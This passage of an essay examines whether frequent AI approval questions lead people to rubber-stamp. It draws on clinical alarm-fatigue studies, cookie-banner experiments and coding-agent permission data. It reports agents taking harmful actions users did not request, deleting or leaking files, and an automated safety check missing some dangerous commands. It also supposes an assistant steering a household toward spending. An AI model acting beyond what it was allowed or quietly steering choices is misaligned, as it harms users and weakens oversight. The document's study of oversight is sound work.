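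A nurse can also be right to delay checking an alarm. If one alarm in 21 is real and each takes two minutes to check, the nurse spends about 42 minutes for every event found. That time is well spent if the event is a cardiac arrest. But if the alarm is for a dip in blood oxygen that usually corrects itself, a nurse preparing another patient's medicine may do more good by finishing first. The nurse should break off only if the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the harm of a delay, exceeds the harm of the interruption.

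This calculation can become automatic. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians who see many false warnings can start to override warnings out of habit, including ones that could prevent harm.

### Alarms at the bedside

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day per occupied bed. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. One patient, whose weak signal the software kept misreading, produced 45 per cent of the alarms they checked, so the figure might be quite different in another month.

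Even the true alarms seldom needed treatment. The monitors correctly detected 168 runs of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device was already dealing with the problem. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Another patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and the monitor issued an alarm for it 15,296 times in a six-day stay because nobody had changed the settings.

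These counts don't measure how staff react to the alarms they hear. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports a study in which a team that included the paediatrician Christopher Bonafide filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours. When an alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long a nurse took to enter or look in. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

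| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, responses after the most non-actionable alarms were slower because a minority of alarms waited a very long time. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, the median response took 8.3 minutes, slightly less than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But a quarter of alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or more, compared with about 18 minutes or more after fewer than 30. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were.

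A larger study by Bonafide and colleagues did adjust for such things. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the team filmed the care of 100 children, whose monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 needed action. After adjustment, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected how fast nurses responded. But nurses responded faster if earlier alarms had needed intervention, taking 5.5 minutes rather than 10.7. Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two took 10.6.

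The nurses also used what they knew about each alarm. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to others in 10.4. They took longer when a child's family was in the room, perhaps because a parent would call for help if something were wrong. Only one alarm in 235 was useful, and a nurse who ran to every one would have little time for anything else, so much of what looks like fatigue here could be good judgement. Children who had already had an alarm that needed action may also have been sicker, which would be a reason to hurry even if the nurses hadn't become more alert.

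### Warnings on the doctor's screen

Prescribing software often warns doctors when a drug could interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, and doctors can override the warning. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite studies in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of such alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a median override rate of 87 per cent for interaction warnings. Many of these overrides are correct, since doctors often have information about a patient that the software lacks, so an override rate is a poor measure of inattention.

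Ancker and colleagues examined records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance was also 10 per cent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

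If the 30 per cent figure holds across the whole range, acceptance falls steeply enough to support the objection that asking is self-defeating. Two reminders a visit would lead to 1.4 times as many acceptances as one, and three to about 1.5 times as many. The total would then fall, until six reminders produced about as many acceptances as one. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit, so was already near the peak.

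But the figure comes from comparing different clinicians, so we can't be sure that the same clinician would accept fewer reminders if the software showed more. Those who received the most reminders may have had the least relevant ones. Ancker and colleagues also mention an influential review that found no relationship, across studies, between the number of alerts and the proportion overridden.

The evidence for habituation is weaker. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for people over 65. Doctors probably accepted it less often later in the season because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. In an earlier study they cite, however, doctors' response rate to alerts inviting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

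Alerts that are usually worth reading seem to hold people's attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that appear only when a doctor prescribes certain painkillers to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 warnings, or 63 per cent. The yearly rate stayed between 60 and 66 per cent from 2020 to 2024, with no lasting decline. But there were fewer than 500 warnings a year on average, and doctors might not respond as well to one every few minutes.

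### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

If alarms dull people's attention, removing useless ones should restore it. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018), Bonafide, Localio and colleagues randomly assigned four of eight children's wards to discuss the monitors with the most alarms at a daily staff meeting. Staff could then widen a child's alarm limits or stop monitoring. Children whose alarms were discussed had 97 fewer alarms a day than children whose alarms weren't. But each ward discussed fewer than one child a day on average, and the alarm rate for whole wards hardly changed. None of the discussed children had an emergency related to changes in their monitoring. The researchers didn't measure whether nurses responded faster to the remaining alarms, so the study doesn't show whether having fewer alarms restored their attention.

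*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies of how nurses manage alarms. The programmes studied mostly reduced useless alarms and nurses' reported fatigue. In one children's unit, staff adjusted the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15 per cent and cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43 per cent. In another programme, total alarms rose. The studies rarely measured what happened to patients, and none was a large multi-hospital randomised trial. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) also found little direct evidence about patient safety.

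According to *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses wearing a smartwatch that helped them triage alarms responded to actionable ones in a median of 3.3 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes without it. They also responded faster to alarms that needed no action. An alarm that takes little effort to check is worth checking even when it is probably useless, and the same should be true of an assistant's questions.

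### The wasted question

A question about Lisbon and Barcelona can't be false, so the counterpart of a false alarm is a wasted question, one the couple don't care about or have already answered. Asking someone to choose between two bunches of bananas is like sounding a hospital alarm for a run of ventricular tachycardia that ends by itself. The trigger fires correctly, but it interrupts someone when there is nothing worth doing. Asking the couple again about a trade-off they settled last week is like announcing the same patient's atrial fibrillation 15,296 times.

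Under the disagreement trigger, an assistant that makes 300 choices a day for a household asks about 38 of them. If the household cares how 40 of the 300 turn out, the trigger should fire for about 12.6 per cent of those 40, as it does for the rest, because incomparability has little to do with the stakes. The assistant would then ask 5 questions that matter to the household and 33 that don't. About 13 per cent of its questions would be worth asking, roughly the proportion of alarms that needed action in the intensive care unit in the first Philadelphia study.

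The household would have a worse filter than the nurses, though. In the base-rate example, an alarm raises the chance that a patient needs help from one in 1,000 to about one in 21. Incomparability doesn't raise the chance that the household cares, since 13 per cent of the questions matter to it, the same share as for all its choices. The trigger can identify choices that the assistant has no basis for settling, but not which of them the household would want to settle.

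A stricter trigger wouldn't raise the share of questions that matter. Under the close-split trigger, the assistant would ask 13 questions a day, and on average only 1.7 of them would matter. The household would also lose most of the questions worth asking. That loss would be worthwhile if the number of questions wore people down, but not if the share of useless ones did. The larger Philadelphia study and the genetic warnings support the second explanation, while the New York figures are consistent with both.

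The finding that people respond less to signals that rarely matter should carry over to questions, because it depends on people learning whether responding is worthwhile, not on whether the signals are true or false. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, the tendency to respond to a signal about as often as responding has been worthwhile. A household that did this would think properly about 13 per cent of its questions, or five a day. If it couldn't tell in advance which five mattered, it would on average think properly about fewer than one of them. Nurses avoid much of this loss because alarms differ in sound. On the San Francisco monitors, the most serious alarms beeped three times and the least serious audible ones beeped once.

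The household could usually tell whether a question mattered by reading it. If that took five seconds, it could read all 38 in about three minutes and would have little reason to ignore them. But if each question took a minute to understand and 11 minutes to recover from, the 33 that didn't matter would take up more than six and a half hours, and the household would be right to stop reading the questions. Overload should also be a problem here, since someone who receives several long questions at once is in the same position as a nurse with several patients.

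Miss rates from alarm research don't apply to questions about incomparable options. A nurse who overlooks a real alarm may lose a patient, and researchers can count such misses by comparing alarms with what happened. A couple choosing between Barcelona and Lisbon who answer "Barcelona" without thinking haven't made an error of this kind, because neither city is better for them. The exception is when the assistant wrongly treats the options as incomparable. If one of the couple can't stand crowds and the assistant doesn't know it, Lisbon may be better for them, and a careless answer would be a mistake.

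The hospitals' tolerance for useless alarms doesn't carry over to an AI's questions either. A monitor that sounds 235 times for each useful alarm may be defensible if that alarm saves a child's life, but being asked about a weekend away isn't worth 234 wasted questions. Sartre's student might reasonably put up with many more wasted questions than the couple would, if that meant he was asked whether to go to war.

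Doctors who have stopped reading warnings override them, and the prescription goes through as they wrote it. The couple can't override the assistant's question, because they have no hotel until they answer it. If they are tired of being asked, the quickest way to get past the question is to pick one of the options, so a careless choice would look the same as a considered one.

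## What rubber-stamping means when neither option is better

When the assistant suggests Barcelona, the couple may tap "yes" for several reasons. They may have talked over both cities and settled on Barcelona. They may have delegated the choice months ago by telling the assistant to decide any booking under 500 euros. They may have looked at both cities, found that they would be happy with either, and accepted the suggestion. Or they may have tapped without taking in what they were agreeing to, which is rubber-stamping.

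A person rubber-stamps an AI's suggestion if they approve it, would have approved a plainly worse one in its place, and never decided to leave such choices to the AI. Suppose an assistant suggests Barcelona to a couple choosing between two cities. If they are happy with either city, they aren't rubber-stamping, because they would still refuse Barcelona if the only hotel cost twice what they usually pay. If they had delegated the choice, they might let that hotel through, but they aren't rubber-stamping either, because they accepted the risk in advance and could say where the assistant's authority ends.

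This definition doesn't depend on speed, since someone who has wanted to see Barcelona for years needs only a second to agree. Delegation can be hard to tell from habit, however. People who have tapped "yes" for six months may say they trust the assistant, and it's hard to know whether they decided that beforehand or thought of it when asked.

### Why the usual measure fails

Researchers usually detect careless approval by looking for mistakes. They call over-reliance on a machine's suggestions automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (a 2026 study of pathologists) describes a common way to measure it, which is to count the cases where a person's first judgement was right but a wrong suggestion changed it. If Lisbon and Barcelona are incomparable, approving either is not a mistake, so the couple show no automation bias by this measure, however carelessly they approve.

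The puzzle for the objection's fifth premise is what rubber-stamping does wrong in that case.

### Whose choice it was

One answer is that the choice is no longer the couple's own. Someone who taps without reading hasn't made the kind of commitment that Chang thinks can create a reason. The couple end up in Barcelona because of how the assistant worded its message.

But a couple who accept the suggestion because they don't mind where they go haven't committed to anything either, and they don't seem to have lost much. People lose something by rubber-stamping only when they would have wanted to make the choice themselves, as Sartre's student plainly would have. The household in the earlier example cares about roughly 5 of its assistant's 38 daily questions, so it loses at most about 5 choices a day this way.

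Rubber-stamping also misleads other people, because the approval is recorded as a person's decision. Suppose a recruitment system finds two candidates on a par and suggests one, and the hiring committee approves without reading either file. The other candidate will be told that a committee weighed both applications. If the system had openly drawn lots, the candidate would at least know how the decision was made. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a similar argument by Ben Green, that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice.

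### Many small pushes in one direction

Rubber-stamping can also matter over a series of choices. An assistant that always suggests the nicer hotel may push the household towards spending more, even though no single booking is a mistake.

Research on defaults, the options that take effect unless people change them, gives an idea of how much an assistant's suggestion might sway people. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, comparing those who had to opt out of something with those who had to opt in. Where the choice was yes or no, people ended up with an option 27 percentage points more often if it was the default. The effect was larger for consumer decisions than for environmental ones, and larger when people read the default as a recommendation, which is what an assistant's suggestion is.

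The 27 points are only a rough guide, because the results varied a great deal. Ten of the 58 effects were indistinguishable from zero, and two went in the opposite direction. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) also cites more recent policy studies, including one in which making donation the default did not increase donations.

If the results of those studies applied to the household, an assistant that always suggested the nicer option and one that always suggested the cheaper option would get different answers to about 10 of the 38 questions a day. If the nicer option costs 2 euros more on average, the difference comes to over 7,000 euros a year. If the household rubber-stamped every suggestion, all 38 answers would differ.

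Yet it's hard to show that the household is worse off. Someone who gave price a weight of 0.4, which is permissible, would also always take the nicer option in these cases. Following the assistant might even work out better than answering on a whim. A household that pays 10 euros for a slightly better breakfast one day and refuses to pay 10 euros for a much better room the next could have had more comfort for the same money. An assistant that always used the same weights would avoid this.

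So the objection to steering has to be about who sets the direction. A company that earns commission on expensive hotels has a reason to build an assistant that leans towards comfort in every close case, and nobody could tell from a single booking. The household might also accept the weighting in each choice but refuse the extra 7,000 euros a year if they saw it as one sum.

### Missing the option that really is worse

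The assistant will sometimes be wrong to treat options as incomparable, as when it doesn't know that one of the couple can't stand crowds. If this happens with one question in 20, and the assistant suggests the worse option in half of those cases, the household gets about one bad suggestion a day. Someone who approves out of habit would miss a bad suggestion that they could have caught by reading the question.

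Evidence on how readily people accept wrong suggestions is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

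*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task with advice from an AI. People gave up their own answer for the AI's wrong one at a rate of 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The experiment doesn't show what happens after months of daily questions, but it counts against the idea that people simply defer to machines.

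Automation bias also seems to depend on how hard a suggestion is to check. Most research links it to multitasking, but *Stuck on Suggestions* cites evidence that it also occurs when people have only one task, possibly because the machine's output is complicated to check. An assistant's suggestion to go to Barcelona is hard to check unless the message includes what Lisbon offers. "Barcelona, 90 euros more, and very busy that weekend" gives someone who hates crowds a chance to object.

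### What later systems learn

An approval may also become training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. A tired person approves plans that an alert one would have questioned. If developers count those approvals as success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder. The paper doesn't measure whether this happens.

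The household's assistant could go wrong faster, because it learns from a single person. Suppose it starts with permissible weights on price from 0.4 to 0.6 and suggests the comfortable hotel in a case where the tipping point is 0.5. The household taps "yes" without reading. The assistant infers that the weight on price is at most 0.5 and halves its range. Two more thoughtless approvals, at tipping points of 0.45 and 0.425, leave it with a range from 0.4 to 0.425. Questions drop from 38 a day to about 5, which looks to the household as if the assistant has learned their preferences, but it now leans towards comfort in nearly every case it used to ask about.

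People who don't mind which option they get send the same false signal. The assistant can avoid this problem by not learning from approvals of its own suggestions, or by learning only from answers to neutral questions, though it would then have to keep asking.

### Whether repeated requests train people to accept

Premise 5 is that a stream of questions produces rubber-stamping, so the objector has to show more than that rubber-stamping is possible. Websites and software have asked people for consent for decades, and they provide some of the longest experience of the effects of repeated requests.

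Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) reports a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw one of 12 versions of a consent request. Polite wording, and buttons that stressed that the decision was voluntary, made people less likely to consent. People were more likely to accept blindly the more the request resembled a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that clicking through such agreements has accustomed people to accepting. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because the experiment varied how the request looked and not how many requests people had seen before.

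Cookie banners allow a more direct test. They ask visitors for permission to store small files on their computers, often to track what they do. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) paid Americans to install a browser extension that replaced websites' banners with the researchers' own for a week. During ordinary browsing, people accepted all cookies in 61 per cent of their choices on a neutral banner. Half the participants saw a banner at most every 10 minutes and the other half at most every 60 minutes. This difference had no significant effect on what they chose.

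This experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test of the premise, and its results don't support it. But it lasted only a week, and people who had already seen years of banners may have had little attention left to lose. Because it measured what people chose, it could also miss a loss of attention in people who kept clicking the same button.

The banner's layout mattered more than its frequency. Hiding the button for rejecting cookies behind an extra click reduced rejections by 17.8 per cent on websites the researchers asked people to visit and by 9.4 per cent in ordinary browsing. Moving "accept all" to the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8 per cent, and greying out the other buttons raised it by less than 2 per cent. An assistant that offers "Book Barcelona" and "More options" hides Lisbon in the same way, which probably steers the couple more than naming Barcelona first would.

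Closing the cookie banner without choosing was the second most common response, and 52.2 per cent of participants wrongly believed that this rejected the cookies. On most American websites it accepts them. Silence is therefore poor evidence of agreement. If an assistant books Barcelona unless it hears otherwise, the couple may believe they had said no.

Regulators have begun to treat the number of consent requests as a problem in itself. An EU directive has required websites to get consent for most cookies since 2009, and banners spread further after the General Data Protection Regulation raised the fines in 2018, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people set their choice once in their browser and stopping websites from asking again for at least six months.

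The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, 2026. It dropped the browser setting. It would instead exempt six purposes from consent, such as counting a site's visitors, and make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, and negotiations between the two can start only after that.

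The research supports the single browser choice that the Council dropped. Farronato and colleagues estimate that if every website had a banner, answering them would take about $4 worth of each person's time a week. They estimate that the browser choice would leave people $3.70 a week better off than the best-designed banner would, and that people who choose differently on different websites would gain too. Most people's answers seem to vary too little between websites to be worth asking for on each one.

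### Five tests

Several measures can help to show whether a principal is rubber-stamping.

The most useful test is to have the assistant toss a coin to decide which of two incomparable hotels to suggest. A hospital couldn't do this with doses of medicine, because half the suggestions would be wrong. Here neither suggestion is wrong, which makes careless approval hard to notice but also makes the experiment harmless.

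Suppose two households each answer 200 questions, with the assistant suggesting the comfortable hotel in 100 and the plain one in the other 100.

| | Chose comfortable when the assistant suggested it | Chose comfortable when the assistant suggested plain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household A | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 60 points |
| Household B | 85 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 5 points |

If the assistant had only ever suggested comfortable hotels, both households would have approved 85 per cent of its suggestions and looked the same. The swap shows that Household B likes comfort and would mostly have picked the comfortable hotel anyway. In Household A, the suggestion decided about 60 per cent of the answers. Another 25 per cent were for the comfortable hotel whatever the assistant suggested, and 15 per cent were for the plain one. This assumes that nobody picks a hotel because the assistant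 *didn't* suggest it. With 200 questions, the 60 per cent estimate is accurate to within about 11 percentage points. At 38 questions a day, the test takes a little over five days.

The 60 per cent measures the assistant's influence and doesn't show whether Household A was careless, because people who don't mind which hotel they get would also follow the coin. To tell carelessness from indifference, the assistant can suggest a plainly worse option, such as a hotel that is both more expensive and dingier than the alternative. Suppose it does this 20 times. If Household A approves 2 of the 20, it was reading the questions and mostly didn't mind which hotel it got. If it approves 12, or 60 per cent, then nearly every time it followed the coin, it did so blindly. A household that had delegated the choice might also approve the worse hotels, so the tester should first ask whether it has.

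Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing people who supervise AI agents with planted errors, and suggest that a missed error could trigger a break or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to score well on it. A household should agree to the test in advance, and the assistant must not book any hotel planted as an error. Even then, people who know that some suggestions are deliberately bad may trust the good ones less.

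If the assistant asks "Lisbon or Barcelona?" without recommending either, it can't test for rubber-stamping by swapping its suggestion, but it can reverse the order of the options. Someone who always taps the first option will switch cities when the order changes. A slight leaning towards the first option would be much harder to detect. If order shifted answers by four percentage points, the assistant would need about 5,000 questions to detect the effect reliably, which would take more than four months at 38 questions a day. A single switch is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since people who can't rank two options may well answer differently from one week to the next.

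Asking for a reason is another test for rubber-stamping. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers record a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements. The couple can't truthfully answer that Barcelona is better, because the options are incomparable, but they can answer "we've both read about Gaudí since we were students", which is a reason to go that doesn't apply to Lisbon. "It looked good" would fit either city, so it wouldn't show that they had considered the choice. However, people can invent reasons afterwards. Typing a reason could also easily take longer than the decision, so the test suits a few important questions better than all 38.

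Response time is easy to measure but also easy to misread. Böhme and Köpsell treated quick responses as a sign that people weren't thinking, which is reasonable for a page of legal text. But if Elson is right, spending only a moment on bananas is sensible. A better test is whether people take longer when more is at stake. If the household spends three seconds on bananas and three seconds on a two-week holiday, it probably isn't reading about the holiday. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose checking whether people ask for more information as the stakes rise.

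An assistant can also avoid the problem by asking for the person's view before showing its suggestion. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced over-reliance, although people liked and trusted the other designs more. That trade-off matters less for incomparable options, where the assistant has no advice to withhold. It can ask "Lisbon or Barcelona?", which the couple can't answer just by tapping "yes".

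## What people do when AI agents ask for approval

Programmers who use coding agents have left the largest record of people answering an AI's questions. A coding agent writes software by reading and editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before running a command, which can mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Some also write a plan and wait for the programmer to accept it before starting work.

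Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks users for permission to take individual actions and for approval of its plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93 per cent.

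Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many users click without reading. They may, but the figure isn't enough to establish that, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agent, Codex, inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it may act freely. The other 720 would have interrupted a user who was approving actions by hand. Instead, a second AI reviewed them, approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so a person had to deal with only three. The second AI considered every request and still approved 99 per cent, so an attentive person might well approve 97.

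### A planted command

Anthropic also tested people's attention in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were interested in. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

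Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands past its automated check, an AI model that decides whether an action is safe enough to go ahead, and it blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The two sets of decisions overlapped as follows.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

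The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Adding one of these testers after the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers also did worse late in a session. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is some of the most direct evidence for the objection's fourth premise, that frequent questions wear down attention. But each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If the command appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would have been the fastest clickers, and they might have missed it anyway. Fatigue within the session can't explain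 most of the failures, because about 83 per cent of the testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it.

The study has two larger limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial reason to want the agent to run for longer without stopping. The company reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the check still let 11 per cent of the commands through and wants more independent confirmation that it can resist malicious instructions.

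The other limit is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command would have destroyed nothing they cared about. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Some interviewees said they paid less attention when an agent was working in a controlled environment. In the survey, 82 per cent of those who answered the questions on permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in such an environment. Some of Anthropic's testers may also have assumed, reasonably, that a mistake would do little harm. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

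Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users had chosen which of the two to use, so those who approved by hand may have been doing different work.

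The 89 per cent figure may also overstate how well the check works, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier account describes a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than employees wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. Anthropic called the check a substantial improvement for people who already let the agent run without any prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every request carefully.

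On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Safe actions now go ahead without a prompt. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for approval. Large organisations had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced that the check would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

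*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which people were much better at telling requests apart. The 113 participants, who didn't work in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. The group that had to approve or refuse every action allowed 94 per cent of the necessary actions but only 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Most of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, but only a fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

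This group spent about eight seconds on each decision, close to the ten seconds assumed earlier for a short question. They had only 18 requests to answer, and each request described in plain language what would happen. Programmers often have to judge from a line of code, and they have many more requests to answer. Because the two experiments differed in all these ways, the results don't show which difference mattered most. But together they are evidence against the idea that people approve whatever an AI puts in front of them.

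### Reviewers of AI-written code

Permission prompts take seconds to answer. Reviewing a pull request takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the proposed code before approving it, commenting on it or asking for changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public software projects, and who wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. They ordered each person's reviews from earliest to latest and divided them into tenths.

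Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the agents' pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and their requests for changes halved. The reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52 per cent of people became more approving and 28 per cent became less so.

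Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, for several reasons. The change followed each person's experience more closely than the date. The pull requests didn't get smaller, so they probably weren't easier to review. Reviewers didn't become more lenient towards everyone either. On the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from about 38 per cent in January to 29 per cent in June, while the rate for agents' code rose.

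The rival explanation is that the agents' code improved. Developers updated all the main agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues can't rule this explanation out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting as closely as before, and so would have kept commenting. But better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The link with experience doesn't rule out better code either, because some reviewers probably also gave the agents their tasks and may have learned to write better instructions as they gained experience, which would have improved the code they reviewed.

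Whichever explanation is right, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' pull requests even in their latest reviews, whereas Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. People can become less attentive and still judge much of what they see.

### Why people switch the prompts off

Many programmers have stopped AI agents from asking for approval, whereas the objection was that people who get too many questions would approve whatever the AI suggests. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off the permission prompts entirely or told the agent not to ask again about running commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

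People let Claude Code run without any approvals more often as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent to correct it.

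The practitioners who spoke to Salerno and colleagues gave several reasons for paying less attention to approval requests. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". A third, with three hours to deliver something, had the agent write the code, didn't read it and checked only that it worked. In the survey, 48 per cent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. One third of respondents admitted to having become less careful over time, and some others may not have noticed that they had, or may not have wanted to say so.

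Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found that people also turn off approval prompts because the prompts make it almost impossible to leave an agent working in the background. A person who comes back from lunch to find that the agent stopped two minutes after they left has a good reason to turn the prompts off. This reason is unrelated to fatigue and would apply equally to an assistant that stopped in the middle of booking a holiday to ask about the hotel.

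Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. They judged that problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, so even an attentive user couldn't have made an informed decision. Some reports involved both. People seldom report sessions where nothing went wrong, so these counts can't show how risky it is to let agents act without asking.

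Being careful in general, or knowing the risks, doesn't seem to stop people from approving agents' actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. So did 67 per cent of the other developers, and the difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions in this way than those who didn't. This pattern remained when Wu and colleagues took into account how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be only because the most active users hear of more incidents.

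Differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2 per cent. One person may therefore accept a rate of questions that would make another turn the questions off.

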